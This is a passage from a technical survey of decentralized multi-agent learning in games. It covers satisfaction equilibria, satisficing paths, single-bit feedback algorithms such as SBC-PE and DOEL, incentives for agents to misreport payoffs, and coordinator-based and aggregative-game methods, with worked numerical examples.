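### When the rule gets stuck

Perlaza and colleagues state that the rule reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time if one exists, the numbers of agents and actions are finite, and every agent has a satisfying action whatever the others do. They argue that random draws will eventually produce every joint action. But satisfied agents don't draw new actions, so these conditions don't guarantee this result.

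The earlier three-action game with the single pure equilibrium (Z,Z) is a counterexample when both agents have a threshold of 1. Each can always earn 1 with a suitable reply, and (Z,Z) satisfies both. An agent is then satisfied exactly when it is playing a best reply, so, as with the one-round rules, play that starts at any other joint action never reaches (Z,Z). White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games*, also found the published convergence claims unclear, and in their simulations the rule sometimes settled outside any equilibrium. The search succeeds with probability one if there are finitely many joint actions and, from each of them, some sequence of moves by unsatisfied agents leads to a satisfaction equilibrium.

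Perlaza and colleagues identify another obstacle, the clipping action, which satisfies an agent whatever the others do. Suppose agent 1 has a threshold of 0.4 and agent 2 has a threshold of 0.8. Agent 1 always earns at least 0.5 from B, so once it plays B it never switches. Agent 2 can then earn at most 0.5, so it keeps redrawing its action forever. If the agents start at random, this happens two times out of three, even though (A,A) would satisfy both.

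### One bit from receiver to transmitter

Perlaza and colleagues tested the rule by simulating two transmitter–receiver pairs that share a frequency band. Each transmitter chose among 32 power levels. More power strengthens a transmitter's own signal but adds interference at the other receiver. Each pair needed a data rate of 1.5 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, which requires a signal about 1.8 times as strong as noise and interference combined.

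In this network, full power is a clipping action for transmitter 2, and it leaves transmitter 1 with no power level that works. The rule failed in about 30 per cent of runs, meaning that one transmitter kept its power level for 100 rounds while the other was still changing. Of the successful runs, 80 per cent took fewer than 20 rounds. Favouring power levels that a transmitter had tried less often made little difference. All runs used the same channel conditions, so the failure rate could be quite different in other networks.

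Agents that optimise can do worse here. When Perlaza and colleagues modelled the same pairs as optimisers that must also meet their targets, the only equilibrium satisfied transmitter 2 but not transmitter 1, although both could have been satisfied at once.

The simple rule also gives a satisfied transmitter no reason to save power. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (Rose, Perlaza and colleagues, 2012) adds a payoff that rewards saving. A transmitter gets a score from 0 to 1 for the share of its maximum power that it saves, plus a bonus β if its receiver reports success, and then rescales the total. It knows its own power, so the receiver still sends only one bit. The transmitters use these payoffs in a version of mood-based trial-and-error learning that favours Nash equilibria with high welfare. If β is larger than the number of pairs, satisfying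 one more pair adds more to welfare than all possible power savings together. The favoured equilibria are therefore those that satisfy the most pairs and, among these, use the least power.

Rose and colleagues simulated four pairs with five channels and eight power levels, which gives about 2.6 million joint actions. In 1,000 runs of 6,000 rounds, all four pairs were satisfied after about 600 rounds on average, and they reached the lowest total power that satisfies them all after about 2,200. Trial and error never settles permanently, but it also doesn't leave a transmitter at full power just because full power works.

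Mériaux, Perlaza and colleagues (2012), in *Achievability of Efficient Satisfaction Equilibria in Self-Configuring Networks*, use a rule that does settle. A transmitter tries a random power level and adopts it if it works, unless the old level also worked and was lower. They simulated three transmitters over 600 steps, with one joining after 200 steps and another leaving after 400. Transmitters that always chose the lowest power level that worked fell into a loop when the newcomer arrived, and the network stayed unsatisfied. Under the random rule they reached an equilibrium in all three phases, though more slowly. The proof assumes that every transmitter has a power level that works whatever the others do, which Mériaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. It excludes the lock-out that Perlaza and colleagues observed.

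White and colleagues apply regret matching with a payoff of 1 when an agent is satisfied and 0 when it is not. At a correlated equilibrium of this 0–1 game, no agent can raise its probability of being satisfied by deviating from its recommended action. The payoff-only version of regret matching needs only the agent's own past actions and satisfaction bits. In two resource-allocation examples, regret matching almost always reached a state in which no unsatisfied agent could become satisfied by changing only its own action, while the simple rule sometimes did not.

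### When "satisfied" means playing a best reply

In the best-reply version of the rule, agents that are playing a best reply keep their strategies, and the others may change to anything, including something worse. A sequence of strategies that follows this rule is called a satisficing path. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proved that in every finite game, a satisficing path leads from any starting strategies to a Nash equilibrium. The path needs at most as many moves as there are agents.

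The theorem depends on mixed strategies. With pure actions alone, the three-action game has no satisficing path from (X,X) to (Z,Z). With mixed strategies, two moves are enough:

1. At (X,X), agent 1 earns 1 and must stay, while agent 2 earns 0 and may move. Its best reply is Y, but suppose it instead plays X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6.
2. Agent 1 now earns 0.4 and could earn 0.6 with Y. Agent 2 earns 0.6 and could earn 1 with Y. Neither is playing a best reply, so both may move to Z at the same time.

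The general proof uses the same trick. At each step, the unsatisfied agents move to strategies that leave all of them unsatisfied and make at least one more agent unsatisfied. If this continues until nobody is satisfied, all the agents can move to a Nash equilibrium in one step. Otherwise it stops when the unsatisfied agents can no longer make another agent unsatisfied without one of them becoming satisfied. The unsatisfied agents then move to an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the satisfied agents' strategies are fixed. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that the satisfied agents are still playing best replies after that move, so the result is an equilibrium of the whole game.

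When agents' choices are more restricted, there may be no path to equilibrium even without ties. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) considers agents that may only use pure actions. With two agents, a path exists if the game has a pure equilibrium at which each agent would do worse by switching. In one example with three agents, the only pure equilibrium cannot be reached from any joint action that satisfies exactly two of them.

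### A path is not an algorithm

The theorem shows that a path exists, but it does not give agents a way to find it. In Yongacoglu and colleagues' proof, an analyst chooses every move centrally. The analyst must know everyone's payoffs to tell which strategies would make satisfied agents dissatisfied, and the last move can require computing a Nash equilibrium, which is believed to be computationally hard. Because the moves depend on the whole game and can be discontinuous, the theorem does not conflict with Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for smooth uncoupled rules.

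The theorem implies that if unsatisfied agents try strategies at random, at least one path leads to equilibrium from any starting point. No agent has to know whether the others are satisfied. But agents drawing from a continuum of mixed strategies have no chance of hitting a particular one exactly, so a practical rule must count an agent as satisfied when it is within some tolerance ε of a best reply. This enlarges the target, but it also means that more agents stop changing strategy. The 2024 paper left open whether paths still exist for small positive ε in every finite game.

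Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) had already proved, in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, that such paths exist in Markov games with two agents and in symmetric Markov games with any number of agents. In a symmetric game, all agents have the same options, and if two agents swap actions, their costs are swapped too. They also give a learning algorithm for symmetric games, in which each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs. All agents hold their policies fixed for a long phase, during which each estimates how far its policy is from a best reply. Then the satisfied agents keep their policies, and the others choose new ones from a finite grid, sometimes at random. If every agent uses the algorithm, play reaches an ε-equilibrium with high probability.

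The 2024 proof did not extend to general Markov games because it treats an agent's payoff as a polynomial in the others' probabilities. It relies on the fact that a polynomial that is zero at infinitely many points along a line is zero along the whole line. In a Markov game, an action's value also depends on the best play in later states, so it is not generally a polynomial. *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each agent in each state as a separate virtual agent and groups together those that belong to the same real agent. A group must keep its strategies only if all its members are playing best replies. The payoffs in this larger game are analytic functions, which are smooth enough for a similar argument to work. In every Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions, a satisficing path therefore leads from any strategies that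 depend only on the current state to an equilibrium. This too is an existence theorem for exact best replies.

### Who sets the threshold?

The main objection to satisfaction equilibrium is that the outcome depends on the thresholds, which the theory does not specify. The table shows the results of the simple rule for the two firms when they start at random.

| Thresholds of agents 1 and 2 | Joint actions that satisfy both | Where play ends | Average long-run payoffs |
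|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | All four | Wherever it starts | 0.53 and 0.53 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | (A,A), (B,B) | (A,A) in 1/4 of cases, (B,B) in 3/4 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | (A,A) | (A,A) | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | None | Never settles | 0.53 and 0.53 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | (A,A) | (A,A) in 1/3 of cases; otherwise agent 1 stays at B and agent 2 never settles | 0.67 and 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well, but to choose it the designer had to know roughly what the firms can achieve together, which is partly why the agents themselves need little information. Firms with different owners may also have different thresholds, and in the last row the firm with the higher threshold earns less.

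The objection is weaker when the task sets the threshold. A voice call needs a certain data rate and gains little from more, so an engineer can set the standard without studying the game. Even then, it may be impossible to meet every user's standard at once. *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks* proposes a weaker concept, which allows some agents to be unsatisfied as long as none of them could become satisfied by changing alone. White and colleagues' regret matching usually reached such a state. But the concept also allows bad outcomes, including (B,B) at a threshold of 0.8. White and colleagues note that nobody has proved that such states always exist, and that finding one is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method for all games.

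*Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) replaces the payoff threshold with a rank. Each agent i must play one of its kᵢ best actions against what the others are doing, so kᵢ = 1 for every agent gives a pure Nash equilibrium. A rank doesn't depend on the scale of payoffs, but an agent has to compare its actions to check it, which takes information that a threshold test doesn't need. The rank is also crude in small games, because when an agent has two actions, kᵢ = 2 allows both.

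An agent can also adjust its own threshold. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, modify an earlier algorithm in which each agent starts with a high threshold, often called an aspiration level, and gradually relaxes it towards the payoffs it receives. Suppose both firms start at 1 and move their thresholds 1 per cent of the way towards their latest payoff after each round. At first no payoff satisfies them, so they play at random and their thresholds fall. The thresholds drop below 0.9 after about 25 rounds and would take about 160 more to reach 0.6. Until then, only (A,A) satisfies either firm. Random play has a one-in-four chance of producing it each round, so the firms are almost certain to find it. They then keep playing it, and their thresholds rise towards 0.9.

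This achieves what a threshold of 0.8 did, without anyone knowing the payoffs in advance. However, the agents must now see the payoffs they receive, so one bit is no longer enough. They must also lower their thresholds slowly and at a similar pace. If agent 1's threshold fell below 0.5 while agent 2's was still high, agent 1 could settle at B and lock agent 2 out. Measurements of payoffs may also be noisy. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) addresses this problem for games in which best replies can lead from every joint action to a pure equilibrium.

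In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich argue that Stimpson and Goodrich's algorithm is likely to reach nearly efficient outcomes when all agents use it. They also argue that selfish agents cannot exploit it in a social dilemma, even though a stubborn opponent could wait for its threshold to fall. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, also by Crandall and Goodrich, modifies the algorithm so that it is both efficient against copies of itself and secure against other opponents.

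## What does one shared bit per round add?

Private satisfaction signals can lead to deadlock, because a satisfied agent does not learn that its own action keeps the others unsatisfied. Agents could avoid this if each told the others whether it was satisfied.

*A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization* (Menon and Baras, 2013) adds a one-bit message to an early version of the payoff-based welfare rule of Marden, Young and Pao. After each round, every agent broadcasts whether it is content or discontent to the agents within range. A content agent that hears from a discontent one almost always becomes discontent too and starts to play at random, but the rest of the rule hardly changes.

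The bits replace the requirement that the game be interdependent. In the earlier example where agent 3 always earned 0.5, agent 1's discontent can make agent 3 search again if agent 3 receives agent 1's bit. Menon and Baras describe a wind farm, where a turbine's wake reduces the power of the turbines downstream but not of those upstream. Discontent can pass downstream through the payoffs alone, so communication links are needed only in the upstream direction. In general, the rule needs a chain of payoff effects or messages from every agent to every other, whatever the joint action.

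If such chains exist, the probability that the agents play a joint action with the highest welfare tends to 1. The experimentation parameter ε must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of εᶜ over all rounds is infinite, where c is the exponent that sets how rarely content agents experiment. With c = 10, ε can fall no faster than about t^(−1/10), so reaching 0.01 takes about 10²⁰ rounds. The theorem gives no guarantee for a finite number of rounds.

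Menon and Baras also note that finding the best joint action is NP-hard in general. Even agents that tried every joint action would not know which was best, because each sees only its own payoff. Sharing one bit per round can make up for this missing information, but it does not remove the computational hardness.

### How a random bit can carry welfare

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, propose the algorithm SBC-PE (single-bit coordination dynamics for Pareto-efficient outcomes). Each agent knows its own weight w in the welfare sum and its own threshold λ, and all agents use the same parameter ε between 0 and 1. Each agent's weighted payoff wu, where u is its payoff, must be below 1.

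1. For K rounds, every agent picks its actions at random, all equally likely.
2. After each round, an agent whose payoff u is above λ broadcasts 1 with probability ε^(1−wu) and 0 otherwise. An agent at or below its threshold always broadcasts 0.
3. If all the bits are 1, each agent adds one to its counter for the action it has just played.
4. After K rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest counter and plays it from then on.

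A bit that reported only whether u was above λ would not distinguish a good joint action from a barely acceptable one. Because an agent sends 1 more often when its payoff is higher, the frequency of its 1s reveals how well it is doing. The agents randomise independently, so the probability that all n bits are 1 is a product of powers of ε, whose exponents add, as in the payoff-based rule of 2014:

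ε^(1−w₁u₁) × … × ε^(1−wₙuₙ) = ε^(n−W),

where W is the welfare of the joint action. Since ε is below 1, this probability rises with W. Unlike under the 2014 rule, the agents keep sampling whatever the bits are.

The table applies this to the two firms, with ε = 0.1, weights of 1 and thresholds of 0.

| Joint action | Welfare | Agent 1 sends 1 | Agent 2 sends 1 | Both send 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
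| (A,A) | 1.8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| (B,B) | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| (A,B) | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| (B,A) | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The firms try all four joint actions equally often, but when both send 1, they have played (A,A) about three quarters of the time. After 100 rounds, each firm's counter is at about 17 for A and about 4 for B. Both then commit to A, although neither has seen the other's actions or payoffs.

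The theorem of Kiremitci and colleagues is much more conservative. For a million rounds, it sets the exploration length K at about 20,000, which guarantees at least a 99.7 per cent chance that the firms commit to (A,A). While exploring, the firms play randomly and together earn 1.05 a round instead of 1.8, so they lose about 15,000 out of a possible 1.8 million. Both K and the expected welfare loss grow only logarithmically with the total number of rounds.

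Each agent needs to know only whether all the bits were 1. A coordinator could therefore collect one bit from each agent and send one bit back, without learning anyone's actions or payoffs.

Engineers had already used a returned bit in this way to align radio transmitters that send the same message together. *A Random Search Framework for Convergence Analysis of Distributed Beamforming with Feedback* (2008) analyses a scheme in which each transmitter shifts the phase of its wave at random. The receiver then broadcasts "keep" if the combined signal has become stronger and "discard" otherwise. According to *Distributed Transmit Beamforming using Feedback Control*, the time needed to align the transmitters grows at most linearly with their number. The receiver's task is easier than a coordinator's task in a game, because the receiver measures the common objective directly and can compare two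 results with certainty. In a game nobody observes welfare, so the agents have to infer it from how often the bits agree.

### What the guarantee costs

Each agent counts only its own actions, so the agents can commit to a poor joint action when several joint actions are optimal. Suppose three agents earn 0.9 each when exactly one of them plays B, and 0.1 each otherwise. The best joint actions are (B,A,A), (A,B,A) and (A,A,B). Each agent plays A in two of the three, so its counter for A rises about twice as fast as its counter for B. All three agents then commit to A and earn 0.1 each, however long they explore. The theorem therefore assumes a unique optimum.

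A nearly tied optimum causes the same problem. If (B,A,A) gives each agent a payoff of 0.92, its welfare is 0.06 higher than that of the other two. Agent 1 will commit to B only if all the bits are 1 more than twice as often after (B,A,A) as after either of the others. That requires ε^(−0.06) to exceed 2, so ε must be below about one in 100,000.

In general, the theorem requires ε to be smaller than M^(−1/Δ), where M is the number of joint actions that meet every agent's threshold and Δ is the welfare gap between the best and second best of these. Under this condition, the best joint action produces more unanimous rounds than all the others together. For the two firms, M is 4 and Δ is 0.8, so any ε below 0.17 works. If ten agents have two actions each, all 1,024 joint actions meet every agent's threshold, and the gap is 0.1, then ε must be below about 10⁻³⁰.

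With ε this small, agents almost never send 1. If the best joint action has a welfare of 8 out of a possible 10, all ten agents send 1 in fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the rounds in which they play it. If the second best has a welfare of 7.9, the theorem's exploration length is more than 10¹³⁰ rounds. Each agent sends only one bit per round however large the game is, but the number of rounds can become very large.

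The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a larger ε often works. Kiremitci and colleagues simulated games with ten agents, two actions each and random payoffs between 0 and 1. They set every threshold at 0.2, which reduces M. If the payoffs are uniformly distributed, a joint action has a probability of about 0.11 of meeting all ten thresholds, so about 110 of the 1,024 joint actions should meet them. With larger values of ε, the agents could settle on a suboptimal joint action, while smaller values required longer exploration. Across 20,000 sampled games, the largest ε that led to the best joint action rose with the welfare gap.

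Agents that see the whole joint action can avoid the problem by keeping one counter per joint action and committing to the one with the highest count. The best joint action then has to lead each rival separately instead of outweighing all of them together. Kiremitci and colleagues remark that this removes the need for a unique optimum or a small ε. With ε = 0.1, a joint action whose welfare is 0.1 higher produces unanimous bits 1.26 times as often, and the agents can detect that difference with a few hundred unanimous rounds for each joint action. Seeing the others' actions therefore greatly reduces the exploration needed.

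### From welfare to equilibria

SBC-PE maximises welfare whether or not the result is an equilibrium. In their 2026 paper, Kiremitci and colleagues extend it to the best equilibrium of a Markov game, and call the method DOEL, for decentralized optimal equilibrium learning. In a Markov game, one round says little about a strategy, since a strategy specifies an action for every state and its value depends on later rounds. The agents therefore explore in phases:

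1. At the start of a phase, each agent draws a pure strategy at random, one action for each state. It keeps this strategy for the whole phase, except that with a small probability it takes a random action.
2. While the others' strategies stay fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. From the states, its own actions and its own payoffs, it estimates what its strategy is worth and what the best possible reply would be worth.
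3. If its strategy falls short of the best reply by more than its tolerance, it broadcasts 0. Otherwise it broadcasts 1 with a probability that rises with the strategy's estimated value, as in SBC-PE.
4. If all the bits are 1, each agent adds one to the counter for its strategy. After the last phase, it commits to the strategy with the highest counter.

The bits can therefore all be 1 only at what the agents estimate to be an approximate equilibrium, and the one with the highest welfare produces the most phases in which every bit is 1. To maximise the product of payoffs instead of their sum, each agent puts the logarithm of its value in the exponent.

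The tolerance determines how much of their own payoff the agents will give up. In the earlier variant, B earns 0.95 against A, so (B,B) is the only equilibrium. With a tolerance of zero, the firms can endorse only (B,B). If each tolerates a shortfall of 0.06, both can also endorse (A,A), which has higher welfare. With unlimited tolerance, DOEL maximises welfare.

The theorem for DOEL bounds the expected welfare loss, compared with always playing the best equilibrium, by the sum of a constant, a term that grows like log T and a term proportional to eT. Here T is the number of rounds and e is the probability of a random action within a phase. The linear term arises because the agents test their strategies against others that sometimes act at random, so they learn the best equilibrium of a slightly different game.

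The constant in front of eT can be large. The equilibrium experiments used three agents, a discount factor of 0.8, and e = 0.15. With these values, the proof's bound on the loss is three times the highest total payoff possible in any game of this kind, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these experiments.

The experimental results were much better. The game had three states and three actions per agent, which gives 19,683 joint strategies. Averaged over 50 runs, the welfare of the leading strategies rose towards that of the best equilibrium over a million phases of 250 rounds each. A variant that mixes exploration with use of the leading strategies improved more slowly. Each agent in this variant sends an extra bit before every phase to signal whether to explore, and all agents explore if at least one signals to do so.

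These runs were close to an exhaustive search, since a million phases allow about 50 trials of each joint strategy. With ten states instead of three, each agent would have 59,049 strategies, and three agents would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint strategies. The agents need little communication by comparison. Each sends one bit per phase, and they could even save all their bits and exchange them once at the end of exploration.

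The estimates also require agents to visit the relevant states often enough within a phase. In the earlier market example, each round in which both firms play A has a one-in-ten chance of ending all payoffs forever. Under random exploration, both firms would play A in about a quarter of the phases, and the market would collapse after about ten such rounds. Payoffs in every later phase would be zero, so the firms could not identify the best equilibrium from what they observed.

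### When bits go missing

Both algorithms assume that every agent receives every bit. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) drops this assumption for games without states. Each agent can exchange messages only with its current neighbours, and links fail at random. An agent cannot simply average the bits it receives, as in many consensus methods, because each bit concerns the actions of one phase.

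Instead, the agents exchange tables with one row per agent and one column for each of the last m phases. Each entry is 0, 1 or missing. An agent merges its neighbours' tables with its own and keeps a value only if every table that has one for that entry agrees. Once a phase is m − 1 phases old, the agent checks its stored tables and counts the phase as endorsed if at least half of the tables with any information on that phase show only 1s for it. With seven agents and m = 5, a table has 35 entries, so the message is no longer one bit.

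An agent checks only the bits that have arrived, so it can make an error if a missing bit was a 0. The proof avoids this error by counting only phases for which an agent has everyone's bits. The chance of having them all is at least (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)^(n−1), where p is the probability that any given link works in a phase. The exploration length in the theorem grows with the inverse square of this bound. For seven agents and p = 0.2, the bound is about 9 per cent with m = 5 and 1.4 per cent with m = 3, so the theorem requires about 47 times as much exploration for the shorter table. The true difference is probably smaller, because the bound ignores bits that arrive through other agents.

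Kiremitci and Sayin simulated seven agents with three actions each, in a game whose three pure equilibria all had lower welfare than the best joint action. Some pairs of agents never had a direct link, and each existing link failed in one phase out of ten. Bits took up to three or four steps to cross the network. With tables of five phases, the agents did almost as well as when every bit arrived. With tables of three phases, they still approached the target, but more slowly and with more variation.

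### What the agents must agree on in advance

The agents know very little about the game, but they must follow the same schedule, with everyone playing at random at the same time during exploration. Suppose firm 2 has already committed to B when firm 1 starts to explore. Both firms send a 1 during 5 per cent of rounds when firm 1 plays A and during 10 per cent when it plays B. Firm 1 therefore commits to B, and the firms stay at (B,B). In DOEL the phases must also coincide, because an agent can test its strategy only while the others keep theirs fixed.

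The designer also has to choose ε and K. The theorem's values depend on the number of feasible joint actions and on the welfare gap between the best two, which no agent can observe. As with the thresholds in satisfaction equilibrium, the agents can do without this knowledge only if the designer has some of it beforehand. A designer who doesn't know the gap can make ε very small to be safe, but must then allow much more time for exploration.

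### Agents with interests of their own

The algorithms also assume that agents report honestly and follow the plan. Menon and Baras state in *Distributed Learning Algorithm for Multi agent Welfare Optimization* (2016), a later version of their work, that their agents are "non-strategic". The following game, from Shah and Marden, shows what can happen when this assumption fails.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
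|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Welfare is highest at (A,A). Suppose both agents use SBC-PE with ε = 0.1 and no thresholds. Over 100,000 random rounds, each agent's counter for A reaches about 4,100 and its counter for B about 2,200, so both commit to A and earn 0.5.

If agent 1 uses 0.01 instead of 0.1 in its message rule, it sends 1 less often after every joint action, but its bit becomes more sensitive to its payoff. Its counter reaches about 1,100 for B and 950 for A, while agent 2's counter is still higher for A. The agents commit to (B,A), where agent 1 earns 0.8 and agent 2 earns nothing. Kiremitci and colleagues show in their paper on DOEL that, in general, an agent's weight in the welfare that the group maximises is proportional to the logarithm of its parameter, so replacing 0.1 with 0.01 doubles its weight.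 They describe the resulting error as small when the agents' parameters are similar, but the formula also implies that a selfish agent can increase its weight by lowering its parameter.

Agent 1 has even simpler options. SBC-PE lets each agent choose its own threshold. If agent 1 sets its threshold at 0.7, it sends 0 after every joint action except (B,A), so only (B,A) can make all the bits 1. If agent 2 does the same, no joint action satisfies both agents, so the counters stay at zero and the agents learn nothing from exploration. Agent 1 could also report honestly during exploration and then play B when agent 2 commits to A. Agent 2 would not react, because it stops adjusting once it has committed.

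DOEL offers some protection, because everyone must be near a best reply before the bits can all be 1. In this game, if agent 2 had a low tolerance, it would send 0 at (B,A), since it could earn 0.2 by switching, and only (B,B) would pass. When there are several equilibria, an agent can still influence which one is chosen. In the game that Talebi simulated, one equilibrium gives each agent 2 and the other gives them 1 and 4. DOEL would choose the second if it maximises the sum of payoffs. The agent that gets 1 there can prevent this by sending 0 whenever its strategy seems to be worth only 1, and the group then settles on the first equilibrium.

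Agents that exchange no messages face the same problem. Shah and Marden show that under the payoff-based welfare rule, an agent can increase its weight by changing one exponent in its own copy of the rule. In the game above, raising that exponent from 1/2 to 1 moves the long-run outcome from (A,A) to (B,A). They also prove that under every completely uncoupled rule that always leads to the highest welfare, some agent in some game has a reason to use a different rule.

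Their proof has agent 1 follow the prescribed rule but feed it false payoffs, replacing 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. With these numbers, welfare appears highest at (B,A), so the rule leads there. Agent 2 cannot detect the deception, because agent 1 behaves exactly as an honest agent with those payoffs would.

Shah and Marden suggest that communication may help make such rules robust. It might expose a faulty agent that always plays the same action, but their argument also covers rules with messages, as long as each agent computes its messages from payoffs that only it can see. An agent that runs the whole rule on false payoffs sends the same bits as an honest agent with those payoffs. To prevent this, the other agents would need independent evidence of its payoffs or a way to penalize the lie.

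## What must a central coordinator know, and can messages between neighbours replace it?

A coordinator that returns one bit per round leaves the agents to search for an equilibrium, while one that collects more information can do part of the search itself. At the extreme, it collects every payoff function and computes an equilibrium before anyone plays.

### Full reports

With ten agents and two actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions, so each agent reports 1,024 payoffs, one for each joint action. The centre then chooses a probability for each joint action. For a correlated equilibrium, these probabilities must satisfy 20 linear inequalities, two for each agent. Welfare is also linear in the probabilities, so finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare is a linear programme, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size.

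Suppose two firms each choose low or high output for a shared market.

| | Firm 2 plays low | Firm 2 plays high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 plays low** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| **Firm 1 plays high** | 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are (low, high) and (high, low). If the firms alternate between them, each averages 0.45. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays low with probability 2/3 and earns about 0.47. Suppose a centre tells a firm to play low. Obeying earns the firm 0.1 less than playing high if the other was also told low, and 0.2 more if the other was told high. It therefore obeys as long as (low, low) is at most twice as likely as the joint action in which it alone plays low. The centre does best by giving (low, low) probability 1/2 and each pure equilibrium 1/4, so each firm earns 0.525. The recommendations must be private, because a firm that knew the other had also been told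 low would switch to high.

In a Nash equilibrium, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear. Computing an equilibrium therefore remains hard, as discussed earlier, even if every agent reports fully to the coordinator.

The linear programme is also large. Nguyen, White and Nguyen (2023), in *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, point out that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents; thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions. In the paper's alternative, which needs no centre, agents report small parts of their payoff functions over many rounds. After each round, every agent tells each other agent what payoff the sender would have received for each of the receiver's possible actions. With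 ten agents and two actions each, every agent sends 18 numbers per round. Each agent then adds up everyone's payoffs and runs a form of regret matching on the total rather than on its own payoff. The method aims for the highest welfare, which in the output game means (low, low), even though either firm could raise its payoff from 0.6 to 0.7 by switching alone. It therefore suits agents that have agreed to pursue the highest total payoff.

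### Lies and privacy

An agent may lie to a centre that acts on its report. Suppose two radio transmitters share one channel. Transmitting alone is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.6 to agent 2, staying quiet is worth 0, and both lose something if they transmit together. In each pure equilibrium, exactly one of them transmits. If both report truthfully, a centre that maximises reported welfare chooses agent 1. If agent 2 instead reports a value of 1, the centre chooses agent 2, and welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This outcome is still an equilibrium, but it favours agent 2. Agent 1 can't undo it by disobeying, because transmitting too would only cause a collision.

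A centre that can collect money can remove the incentive to over-report by letting the agent with the higher report transmit and charging it the other agent's report, as in a second-price auction. If agent 2 over-reported to win, it would pay 0.9 for something worth 0.6 to it.

Another approach is to limit how much any one agent's report can affect the others. Differential privacy, first developed for publishing statistics without exposing any individual, does this. It requires that changing one person's data change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^η, where η is small. If a centre's recommendations to the other agents meet this standard with η = 0.05, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that lies can gain at most about 0.05 through its effect on the others.

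Michael Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman applied this idea in 2014 to large games, in which no agent's action matters much to any other agent. They showed that a centre can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium while protecting each agent's report in this way. In their model, agents could decline to take part, but those who took part could not lie. Ryan Rogers and Aaron Roth then allowed lies in large congestion games, and proved that reporting honestly and obeying the centre is nearly optimal and leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

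The game must be large because privacy requires noise. Suppose a centre publishes how many of 10,000 commuters plan to take a bridge. To meet the standard with η = 0.05, it can add random noise with a standard deviation of about 28 commuters, or 0.3 per cent of the population. If it publishes 100 such counts, simple accounting requires 100 times as much noise in each, or about 2,800 commuters. Tighter accounting reduces this, but with only two firms, the noise would still be much larger than the count itself.

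### Totals and prices

In many games an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the total of everyone's actions. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, give the example of firms that sell the same good, where the price depends on total sales. The centre then has no need for payoff functions. It returns the total or the price, and each agent adjusts its own action:

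new xᵢ = xᵢ + α × (the rate at which agent i's payoff rises with xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the agent's action, now a number instead of a choice from a list, and α is a step size. If the result falls outside the agent's feasible range, the agent moves to the nearest feasible value.

Suppose three firms each make a good at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 10 minus total sales. An extra unit earns a firm the price minus 2 but lowers the price by 1 on everything the firm sells. The profit of firm i, which sells xᵢ units, therefore rises at the rate price − 2 − xᵢ. The table shows two rounds with α = 0.2.

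| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| After round 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| After round 2 | 1.32 | 1.96 | 2.6 | 5.88 | 4.12 |

In round 1, firm 1 calculates 7 − 2 − 0 = 5 and adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to its output. Firm 3 calculates 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 and adds 0.6. In round 2, firm 3 calculates 4.6 − 2 − 2.6 = 0 and keeps its output the same. The firms approach the only Nash equilibrium, in which each sells 2 units at a price of 4 and makes a profit of 4. Each firm needs to know its own cost, the price, and how strongly the price reacts to its sales, but not how many competitors it has.

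The method works here because the game is monotone. Let Fᵢ(x) be the rate at which agent i's cost, meaning its negative payoff, rises with its own action when the joint action is x. A game is monotone if, for any two joint actions x and y,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0.

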